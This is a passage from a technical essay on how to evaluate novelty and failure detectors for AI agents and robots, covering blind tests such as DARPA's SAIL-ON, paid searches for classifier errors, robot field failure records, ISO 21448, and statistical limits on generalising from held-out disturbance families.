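In a blind test, outsiders design the disturbances and keep them secret from the detector's developers until the test is over, whereas field records contain disturbances that nobody chose.

### Separate teams for questions and answers

In February 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the SAIL-ON programme to develop software that can cope with unexpected change. DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) illustrates the aim with a game of chess whose rules change halfway through. The software should detect that the board has grown, or that rooks now move like bishops, and adapt its play.

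DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised earlier research in which the same people developed a solution and created the novelties used to test it. SAIL-ON therefore gave these jobs to separate teams. Some wrote generators, programs that produce novelties in one domain, such as a board game. Others built agents, programs that perform the task and have to notice when it changes. A government team checked the agents independently and prepared a final military test. The generator teams had to make their novelties hard to predict for both the agents and their developers.

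A shared hierarchy guided the generator teams. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, list its eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. In their example, a fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. An agent-level novelty could be a launcher with a longer range, and a relation-level novelty could be a sensor that stops transmitting to the jet. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy may not cover every novelty. DARPA had also warned that levels might be missing, and it asked the generator and agent teams to revise the hierarchy together. The agents' developers therefore knew the categories but not the novelties the evaluators would use.

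### Monopoly with altered rules

One SAIL-ON domain was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes its test platform, GNOME. An agent plays a series of games against three opponents supplied by the evaluators. The first games follow the normal rules. At a point unknown to the agent's developers, the evaluators add a novelty and keep it for the rest of the series. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed.

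The evaluators have about 45 to 50 novelties, in three categories. Attribute novelties change a property of something in the game, such as a rent or a colour. Class novelties add new kinds of object or action, and representation novelties rearrange the board. Some novelties, such as a third die, are obvious, while others, such as a biased die, show up only in the statistics.

In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report their agent's results in an independent evaluation with hidden novelties. Each trial had 100 games. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent signalled after the novelty arrived and never before. The agent won 76% of its games under normal rules.

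| Novelty | Correctly detected | Correctly detected by best rival | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% |
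| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% |

The agent did best on the changes its developers had prepared for. They had given it expected values for rents, dice probabilities and similar attributes. The simulator reported many of the current values directly, so the agent could often detect a change by comparing them with the expected ones. Because the changes were secret, the developers did not know which value would change, but they could guess that one might.

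Many of the missed changes did no harm. The agent correctly detected only 32% of the hard representation novelties, yet it won slightly more games than under normal rules. With the hard class novelties, it won only 29% of its games and made no correct detection in more than half the trials. An average over the nine rows would give these failures equal weight. The results also combine misses with premature alarms, so they don't give a false alarm rate.

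### Eight changes in a smart home

Holder, Eaves and colleagues report both rates in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*. Their test used data from four homes with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. A program had to work out from the readings which of eleven activities, such as cooking or sleeping, the resident was doing. Each trial lasted 200 days. A novelty began on a random day between days 30 and 50 and continued to the end.

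The detector, OTACON, scores each new reading by how improbable it is under a statistical model of normal days, and raises an alarm when the pattern of scores shifts. Its developers didn't learn what the novelties were until the evaluation was over. They had designed OTACON to cope with new kinds of activity, but the evaluation included none because the researchers who built the generator had no recordings of any.

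The table gives the results for each level of the hierarchy, with 90 trials per level. The delay is an average over the correctly detected trials only.

| Level | What changed | Correctly detected | False alarm before the change | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Extra sensors began working | 17% | 0% | 103 |
| Agents | The resident's routine jumped ahead by one to ten months | 94% | 3% | 14 |
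| Actions | Some or all data came from another resident | 90% | 2% | 7 |
| Relations | The sensors in one room went dead | 17% | 1% | 95 |
| Interactions | Visitors came | 91% | 9% | 1 |
| Rules | Cold made motion sensors trigger at random | 57% | 11% | 37 |
| Goals | The resident pretended to go out more often | 87% | 0% | 19 |
| Events | Daily activities sped up | 22% | 0% | 48 |

OTACON correctly detected 59% of the changes on average, but only one of the eight levels had a detection rate near that average. As in Monopoly, some of the misses mattered little. The program recognised activities about as well with extra or failed sensors as before, and Holder and colleagues class such changes as nuisance novelties. Someone responsible for the home might still want to know that every sensor in the bedroom had failed.

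### Hiding the date as well as the disturbance

Every trial contained a novelty that began by day 50. A program that ignored the sensors and raised an alarm on day 51 would therefore have made a correct detection in every trial, with no false alarms and an average delay of about 11 days. OTACON was faster than that on only two of the eight levels.

Holder and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't normally know when a novelty is coming, so it couldn't use this trick. But a detector that eventually raises an alarm for an unrelated reason gets the same credit. One standard method they tested for comparison, which looks for drift in each variable separately, raised an alarm in practically every trial, so its rate of correct detection was almost exactly 100% minus its false alarm rate. It scored 90% on the cold-weather trials, 9% of which had an early false alarm, and 12% on the altered-routine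 trials, 88% of which did.

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, recommend counting correctly detected trials because ordinary accuracy depends on how many normal and altered cases a trial contains. They also report the detection delay. In their tests on the video game Angry Birds, one agent never correctly detected a particular novelty, while another did in 60% of trials. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 altered ones, so an alarm that always went off at the twenty-first level would again have had a perfect detection rate.

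Long trials with no novelty would expose such alarms. OTACON's false alarm rates cover only the 30 to 50 days before each change, but it could raise an alarm at any time in the 150 or more days afterwards. Those rates also reflect the homes more than the novelties, which had not yet started. The four levels tested in one home together had one false alarm in 360 trials, while the level tested only in another home had 10 in 90.

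### What secrecy leaves in place

Developers cannot tune a detector to test novelties that are kept secret, but this protection weakens when evaluators reuse their material. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically release small sets of the hidden Monopoly novelties so that teams can improve before the next evaluation, which uses the rest. They also publish a separate generator with examples. In later rounds, an agent may therefore face novelties similar to ones its developers have already studied.

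Kejriwal and Thomas add that the evaluation relies on good faith, because an agent could exploit incidental cues in the software instead of detecting the novelty. A physical test could have such cues too. If a technician reached into the scene only before disturbed runs, a detector could learn to respond to the technician.

The people who write the generators are also limited by their imagination and tools. Holder and colleagues, for example, could add visitors because they had recordings of visitors. Generator teams may also discard some ideas. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes judging Monopoly novelties by how much they change a baseline agent's win rate. This removes changes that barely affect that agent, even though they might badly hurt one that plays differently.

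A blind test measures how well a detector handles disturbances that other people thought of. It provides stronger evidence than a test on a family of disturbances the developers held out themselves, because a condition is missing from both the design and the test only if two groups of people failed to think of it. The advantage shrinks if both groups have the same training and work from the same hierarchy and simulator.

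The procedure used for Monopoly and smart homes can be applied to a robot arm, although the detection rates can't. An outside team could bring its own disturbances to the laboratory, mix them with undisturbed runs in random order and make the same visible preparations before every run. The developers would submit the frozen detector's alarms before learning which runs were disturbed.

### Paying people to find misses

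Outsiders who only want to expose a detector's weaknesses can test just the conditions they expect it to miss, instead of a balanced set of disturbances. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for web pages that classifiers would get wrong.

Random checks are an inefficient way to find a classifier's misses. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and a classifier misses 5% of those pages and wrongly flags about 5% of harmless ones. Someone checking 20,000 random pages would find, on average, one miss and about 1,000 wrongly flagged pages.

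Attenberg and colleagues paid workers one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, which were easy to find. The researchers then asked separately for offensive pages that it had passed as harmless, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake.

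The hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the errors formed coherent areas the model had missed and were not just isolated oddities. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest that applied the same idea to photographs.

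The 27% depends on the workers' skill and the rewards as well as on the classifier, so it is not an estimate of how often the classifier errs on ordinary pages. For a robot, the share of runs that end in a failure without an alarm is

Σ P(condition) × P(failure without an alarm, given that condition),

added over all conditions. A successful search shows that the second factor is above zero for one condition, but it reveals nothing about the first. Suppose testers discover that a detector never responds to wet boxes, and that half of all wet boxes slip out of the gripper. If one box in a hundred is wet, the robot will have such a failure about once in 200 runs. If one in a million is wet, it will have one about every two million runs. The testers' discovery looks the same in both cases. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong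 places.

### Automated searches for weak policies

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the search for conditions that make a robot arm's policy fail. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The program, RoboART, edits camera images from the start of normal runs, for example by adding a person beside the table or changing the background. It generates four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all.

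RoboART then uses a novelty detector to predict how often the policy will fail. The detector measures how far the policy's internal representation of an edited image is from those of similar normal images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images flagged. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of normal images flagged matches the policy's failure rate in normal conditions.

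They checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials under 12 conditions. The predicted success rate differed from the real one by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table hardly affected that rate.

RoboART searches for weaknesses in the policy, not misses by the detector. Because its predictions rely on a detector, it would wrongly predict success for a condition that makes the arm fail without changing the first image much, such as a worn gripper pad. Its threshold also wouldn't suit an alarm, because for a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, it would flag about 35% of normal images. Researchers could use RoboART to look for misses by examining the physical trials in which the arm did much worse than predicted,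 but they would have to supply the list of conditions themselves, as Majumdar and colleagues did.

### Failures in a cow barn

Few researchers have tested detectors on failures that occurred while robots were at work. In a systematic literature search for *The Applicability of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Failure Prediction*, Rhijnsburger (2025) found only four related publications on mobile robots. His own study uses records from the Lely Discovery Collector, a robot that clears manure from barn floors.

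The robot navigates using its wheel speeds and two ultrasonic distance sensors, and occasionally bumps into a wall to correct its position. Its wheels slip on wet floors, manure covers the sensors, and cows get in the way. Sometimes the robot gets completely lost and stops until a person rescues it. Rhijnsburger tried to predict these stops.

Rhijnsburger's detector is a type of autoencoder, which scores sensor readings by how badly it rebuilds them. He averaged the score over five minutes so that a brief disturbance, such as bumping into a cow, wouldn't necessarily cause an alarm. He trained the network on 178 normal routes and tested it on 60 normal routes and 37 that ended in failure. The routes came from six robots on several farms.

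Three versions of the detector, which used different sensors, caught 71% to 75% of the failures. Their published precision implies that they also raised false alarms on roughly 13% to 29% of normal routes, which Rhijnsburger considers too many for practical use. Their F1 scores were between 0.64 and 0.76, compared with 0.55 for an alarm that sounds on every route.

Several versions had perfect scores in his earlier tests, each of which covered one robot, one route and one cause of failure. Those tests had only four or five failures each, and the later ones added new routes and robots as well as new causes, so the drop has no single explanation. But a developer who had run only the earlier tests would have expected far too much of the detector.

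### How field records mislead

Even records of real failures can misrepresent ordinary operation. In Rhijnsburger's test, 38% of the routes ended in failure. Suppose only 1% failed in daily use, and the detector caught 75% of those while raising false alarms on 13% of the others. Out of 10,000 routes, it would correctly predict 75 failures and raise 1,287 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 18 would be correct.

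The choice of routes probably also made the detector look better. Rhijnsburger counted a route as normal only if the robot completed it without recovery manoeuvres, and as a failure only if the robot never got back to its base. Routes where the robot got into trouble and recovered fit neither definition, but they are probably the most likely to cause false alarms. He also chose the best of many thresholds, which tends to inflate the scores.

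It isn't always clear what an alarm has detected. Any alarm on a failed route counted as a correct prediction, however early it came. On one route, the score crossed the threshold twice, and Rhijnsburger couldn't tell whether either crossing was related to the eventual failure.

Some failures never enter the records. Attenberg and colleagues distinguish between errors that eventually come to light and those that stay hidden. If a thief uses a customer's card, the bank eventually hears from the customer, but an advertiser may never learn that its advertisement appeared beside hate speech. Similarly, a lost robot blocks the barn until someone fetches it, but a strip of floor it missed may go unreported. A field detection rate therefore covers only the failures that people noticed, which may also be easier for a detector to detect.

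An alarm that stops the robot creates another gap, because nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed. Developers can avoid this by recording the alarms without acting on them, if the robot can safely continue.

Software updates also limit how long a record remains useful. Developers can run a new detector on old recordings, but a new policy would have taken the robot into different situations.

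Serious failures are usually rare, so estimated detection rates have wide margins of error. Catching 27 of 37 failures (73%) is compatible with a true detection rate of about 57% to 85%. The uncertainty is greater for any single cause of failure.

Some failures in the field are foreseeable. Lely's experts could identify causes such as slipping wheels and faulty ultrasonic readings, both of which are to be expected in a barn. To measure how well a detector catches unknown unknowns, its developers would have to list every hazard they know of and freeze the detector before release. They could then score it on failures that were not on the list. Counting these could also help them estimate how many kinds of failure had yet to appear.

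### Unknown scenarios under ISO 21448

The 2022 standard ISO 21448 makes the search for unknown hazards part of the safety process for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but can't handle the situation, such as when a camera fails to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. A dead sensor that nobody anticipated could therefore be an unknown unknown in the sense used here but fall outside ISO 21448.

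The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly and try to make them safe. For unknown ones, they don't have to prove that none remain, but they gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, for example from long road trials, randomised simulations and searches for unusual combinations of conditions. When they discover a hazardous scenario, they can treat it as a known one.

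Long trials can support only modest claims about rare events. If hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). That probability falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without an event. A fleet of 100 robots working around the clock would need 125 days, and if their software had a major update during that time, the data from before the update might not apply to the new version.

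ISO 21448 therefore also requires monitoring after release. The manufacturer must plan how to collect information from the field, judge whether an incident reveals an unreasonable risk, and respond, for instance by changing the software or restricting where the system may operate.

If a robot manufacturer inspected only the recordings its novelty detector flagged, it would never find the failures the detector missed. It would also need customer complaints, records of manual stops and a random sample of runs without an alarm. If inspectors examined 300 of these randomly sampled runs and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all runs without an alarm contained a failure they would recognise.

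## How much the tested families say about an untested one

Inspecting 300 randomly chosen runs supports a claim about all of a robot's runs because every run was equally likely to be chosen. Results on held-out families support a claim about untested families only if the tested families also resemble a random sample. Even then, the sample size is the number of families, not the number of runs. OOD-RL-Bench has nine faults and LIBERO-Plus has seven families, so both samples are small no matter how many runs are simulated.

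### Why more runs help so little

Suppose a detector catches 80% of disturbed runs on average, but its detection rate varies between families with a standard deviation of t. Let s be the standard deviation of a single run's result within a family, counting a catch as 1 and a miss as 0. The observed rate in a family with n runs differs from the overall average for two reasons. The family may be unusually easy or hard, which adds a variance of t², and the runs may be lucky or unlucky, which adds s²/n. Averaging over K independent families divides both by K, so the variance of the average detection rate is

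t²/K + s²/(Kn).

More runs per family reduce only the second term, which comes from variation within families. Suppose t, the standard deviation of the rate between families, is 0.2. A single run from a random family has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Differences between families account for t² = 0.04 of this, which leaves 0.12 for s², the variance within families. Predicting the rate for one new family adds t² to the variance of the error, because that family may be easier or harder than average.

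| Families | Runs per family | Standard error of the average | Error in predicting one new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.084 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.21 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.042 | 0.20 |

With nine families, increasing the runs per family from 20 to 1,000 barely changes either error. Spreading the same 180 runs over 36 families cuts the standard error of the average by about 40%. Treating the 180 runs from nine families as independent would give a standard error of 0.030, less than half the correct figure. In a related argument about testing self-driving cars on public roads, Popov says that a model with a single accident probability per mile can't represent the variation between road conditions, and that its predictions may be too optimistic.

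The value of t depends on the detector and the test. PEDM's rates of timely alarms have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across Haider and colleagues' five disturbances. The standard deviation is 36 points for OTACON's rates across the eight smart-home levels, but only 3 points for the disagreement detector's rates across six LIBERO-Plus families. These figures include some chance variation within families, but they show that 0.2 is a plausible value for t and that a developer can't assume t is small.

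### What has to be true of the families

These calculations treat the tested families and the next one as draws from the same population. Some conclusions require only that the families be exchangeable, as runs must be in conformal calibration. The new family is then equally likely to hold any place in a ranking by difficulty. With nine tested families, it has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being harder than all of them, however detection rates are distributed.

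But the tested families differ from the untested ones in that somebody thought of them. This matters if foreseen families are easier to detect, and there is good reason to think they are, because developers who know about a hazard tend to choose sensors and scores that respond to it. In the blind Monopoly tests, the agent detected changes to attributes such as rents much more often than other changes. Its developers had prepared for attribute changes, although these may also be easier to detect in general.

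Practical choices add to the problem. Researchers stage disturbances that are safe and cheap, and they drop families in which the policy nearly always fails. They usually give each family equal weight, whereas a deployed robot encounters some conditions every day and others once in ten years. The resulting error can raise or lower the estimated detection rate, since testers paid to find misses will pick unusually hard cases. Testing more families doesn't remove this error. If foreseen disturbances are on average 15 points easier to detect than unforeseen ones, a test with 1,000 foreseen families will still overestimate the detection rate for unforeseen ones by about 15 points.

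### When the detector catches every family

Suppose a detector passes on all K families, where passing means, for example, catching at least 90% of the failures in a family. Let q be the probability that it would fail on a randomly drawn family. The probability of K passes in a row is (1 − q)^K. The largest q that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

This is the upper 95% confidence limit for q.

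| Families, all passed | Chance of missing a new one could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With no misses, the limit first falls below 5% at 59 families. A single miss among nine families raises the limit from 28% to 43%.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common Bayesian way to calculate a best guess of the failure probability instead of an upper limit. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m misses in K trials, the estimate is (m + 1)/(K + 2), so nine passes out of nine give 1/11, or about 9%. The starting assumption strongly influences this figure because nine results are too few to outweigh it. The estimate and the upper limit both require the families to be random draws, so neither corrects for a list of unusually easy ones.

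### Changing the result by relabelling

Researchers choose how to divide faults into families, so they also choose K. If a detector had caught all nine lander faults, merging the three variants of scaled motion into one dynamics family would reduce K to seven and raise the limit from 28% to 35%. Counting five severities of each fault as separate families would increase K to 45 and lower the limit to 6%, although the detector would be no better.

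The figure of 6% would be wrong because the 45 variants are not independent. A detector that catches moderate sensor noise will probably catch severe noise too. If the detection rates of variants of the same fault have a correlation of 0.8, the average over 45 variants is only as precise as an average over

45 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 11

independent ones. The extra severities show how a detector responds to weak and strong versions of a fault, but they add little information about new mechanisms.

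Merging families makes them more independent, but it also changes what a pass means. If "sensor faults" is a single family, a detector can pass on the family average while missing every delayed reading. Researchers therefore have to fix the grouping and the pass mark before they see any results, and the limit applies only to new families of similar breadth.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

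Field records offer a way to estimate the share of future failures that will be of a kind nobody has recorded. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, posed the problem in terms of animals. A naturalist catches N animals at random, and n₁ species appear exactly once. The probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

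n₁/N.

Good credited the underlying formula to Alan Turing, and it is now known as the Good-Turing estimate.

Suppose a company has recorded 200 robot failures and sorted them by cause, and 14 causes appear only once. Then an estimated 14/200, or about 7%, of future failures will have a cause that isn't in the records. The last recorded failure had a new cause only if that cause appears nowhere among the other 199 records, which is true of exactly 14 of the 200. If the order of the records carries no information, the last one has a 14 in 200 chance of being one of those 14. The next failure is in nearly the same position, with 200 earlier records instead of 199.

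The estimate is imprecise for a sample this small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.618/N for N failures, whatever the distribution of kinds. With 200 failures, the typical error could be as large as 5.6 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate itself. Reducing this bound to one percentage point would take about 6,200 failures.

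The 7% is a share of failures, not of runs. If the robot fails in 2% of its runs, a new kind of failure will occur in about 0.14% of runs, or roughly once in 700. A novelty detector may catch many of these new kinds, so the share of failures that are both new and missed may be lower than 7%. The shuffling argument can also estimate that share. Suppose the company kept the detector unchanged throughout and it missed 6 of the 14 one-off failures. The last record then has a 6 in 200 chance of being both new and missed, so about 3% of future failures should be both. This estimate requires a record of every failure, including those that raised no alarm.

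### Why a laboratory list won't do

In a laboratory, researchers decide how often each kind of disturbance appears. The lander tests had 20 runs for each of nine faults, so no fault appeared exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate would be 0%. If the researchers had run each fault once, the estimate would have been 100%. Both figures come from the test schedule, so we can't use them to learn about faults missing from the list.

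*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the estimate into software testing, where it has a similar limitation. The paper covers fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find errors. If n₁ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the probability that the next input reveals a new kind is about n₁/n. But this applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If a fuzzer produces only small files, its results can't be used to estimate the risk from large ones.

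Extrapolation can also fail when the sampling changes. After ten minutes of one test, Böhme's fuzzer had reached 70.5% of a program's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7% after fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, and it had suddenly begun to explore a productive area. Moving a robot fleet to a new warehouse could cause a similar jump in new kinds of failure. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that for self-driving cars, software updates and changing environments can undermine the common assumption of a constant failure probability.

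Developers often check an estimate repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it looks good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid whenever the developer stops. The method works like a series of bets that this chance is below some value. In a simplified version where that value is 5%, the stake grows by 5% after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks to a twentieth of its size after each session with one. If the true chance is 5% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Reaching that value, which takes at least 62 sessions without a new kind of failure,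 is therefore good evidence that the chance is below 5%.

Real tests take much longer because new kinds of failure keep appearing. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the full method on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

The method also works when test conditions differ from those in deployment, provided the developer knows by how much. If wet boxes are ten times as common in testing as in use, each failure of a new kind with a wet box counts as a tenth of a failure. No weighting can correct for conditions that occur in use but never in testing, as unknown unknowns do when the tests come from a laboratory list. Li, Hays and colleagues add that their limit ignores severity, so a rare failure that injures someone counts the same as one that drops a sponge.

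### Sensors, roads and the definition of a kind

The number of one-off failures also depends on how finely the failures are sorted. If every failure gets its own category, the Good-Turing estimate is 100%. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 categories by also using the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. With each division, more of the recordings fell into categories with little data. Under an even finer scheme, about 95% were in categories with fewer than five recordings.

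Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good-Turing method, but they calculated these results from the observed frequencies alone. This calculation assigns zero probability to any category with no recordings, so the 95% applies to thinly covered categories, not unseen ones.

A practical definition for robots comes from Li, Hays and colleagues, who suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. A wet box slipping and an oily box slipping would then be the same kind of failure if a stronger grip solves both. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking related estimates by changing the sampling unit. A robot company could do the same by counting the days on which each kind of failure occurred, instead of individual failures, to see whether one bad afternoon had dominated the records.

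Researchers in automated driving have used a different calculation, based on the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use it in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, where they assume that another type of traffic scenario can always be found. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, apply it to highway recordings that a neural network has sorted into categories. They add an imaginary category with a chosen probability and simulate how much data it would take to see every category at least once.

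If the imaginary category makes up 0.1% of traffic, engineers need about 3,000 independent scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and more to see all the other categories too. This calculation helps them plan how much data to collect, but they have to assume the missing category's probability. The Good-Turing method instead estimates the combined probability of all the missing categories from the records.

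### What a conformal guarantee covers

The proof behind a conformal threshold covers only false alarms and doesn't guarantee detection. Römer and colleagues state that their bound concerns FIPER's ability to recognise successes, "not failures", and that a bound for failures would require failure data. Rajaprakash and colleagues calibrated on altered scenes as well as ordinary ones, but they don't assume that the two kinds of run are exchangeable.

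A useless detector can satisfy the same guarantee. If a detector gives each run a random score unrelated to the sensor readings, it can still be conformally calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate, and it will catch about 5% of the failures in any new family. A detector whose score never changes raises no false alarms and catches nothing. The guarantee is therefore compatible with any detection rate from 0% to 100%.

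Developers who have recorded failures can calibrate for detection instead, but the guarantee then covers only failures like the recorded ones. To extend it to a new family, they can treat each family as a single data point. For each of the K tested families, they find the highest threshold at which the detector catches 95% of the cases, and they adopt the lowest of these thresholds. If the families are exchangeable and equally large, the probability that the next one will need a lower threshold is at most 1/(K + 1). The developers therefore need nine families for 90% confidence and 19 for 95%.

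The family that is hardest to detect then determines the false alarm rate. On the lander, PEDM needed a threshold that flagged 88% of normal time steps to catch 95% of the steps with the one-engine fault. Using the lowest of its nine thresholds would therefore set off the alarm almost constantly, and the guarantee would still depend on exchangeability.

### Ranking detectors instead

Defenders of held-out tests can reply that developers need them mainly to expose weak detectors and choose between the rest, not to predict an exact detection rate. They are right about exposing weak detectors, because a detector that misses delayed readings in a fair test has that weakness whether or not the tested families are representative.

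Comparing two detectors can also be easier than measuring one. If their detection rates both have a standard deviation of t across families and a correlation of r, the variance of the average difference, ignoring chance variation within families, is

2t²(1 − r)/K.

With t at 0.2, nine families and a correlation r of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two detectors' rates is 0.042, compared with 0.067 for either rate alone. The difference is more precise only when r is above 0.5, meaning that the detectors tend to do badly on the same families. Choosing easy families also matters less if it raises both detectors' rates equally, but it doesn't always. In Mintun and colleagues' image tests, Patch Gaussian and AugMix were almost tied on the usual corruptions, but AugMix was far ahead on dissimilar ones.

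Even the ranking on the lander is uncertain. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.035 higher than that of time-series features. Its lead was 0.164 on delays and 0.028 on scaled motion, but it was slightly behind on average over the five faults that were neither delays nor dynamics faults. If the nine faults are treated as a random sample, these differences imply a standard error of at least 0.024 for the average lead. The lead is then less than 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence that PEDM would also do better on other faults. With the same variation between faults, it would take at least 17 faults for a lead of this size to reach two standard errors.

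Römer and colleagues tested detectors on five tasks, so their results allow a direct check of whether detector rankings carry over from one task to another, although the tasks are not disturbance families. The table gives the balanced accuracy of FIPER and four earlier detectors, which are described by what they measure.

| Task | Distance from normal observations | Improbability of observations | Unfamiliarity of planned movements | Inconsistency between plans | FIPER |
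|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Suppose a developer had only the four earlier detectors and, for each task, chose the one with the best average on the other four tasks. For sorting, the developer would choose the detector of inconsistent plans, which came last on that task at 0.48. For every other task, the developer would choose the detector of improbable observations. These choices would average 0.66 on the tasks left out, compared with 0.65 for picking one of the four at random and 0.74 for picking the best one for each task. Ranking these four detectors by their averages on the other tasks was therefore almost no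 help in choosing among them.

With FIPER included, the developer would choose it every time. It came first or second on every task, counting ties, and its average lead over the best earlier detector was about 0.09. Some of that lead may not carry over to other tasks, because Römer and colleagues tuned the detectors on the same five tasks. Still, the contrast suggests a large, consistent lead is a much better guide than a narrow one.

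The best available detector may not be good enough. PEDM ranked first on the lander's delayed readings, but it had to flag 85% of normal time steps to catch 95% of the delayed ones. A developer deciding whether to let a robot work near people needs an absolute detection rate rather than a ranking.
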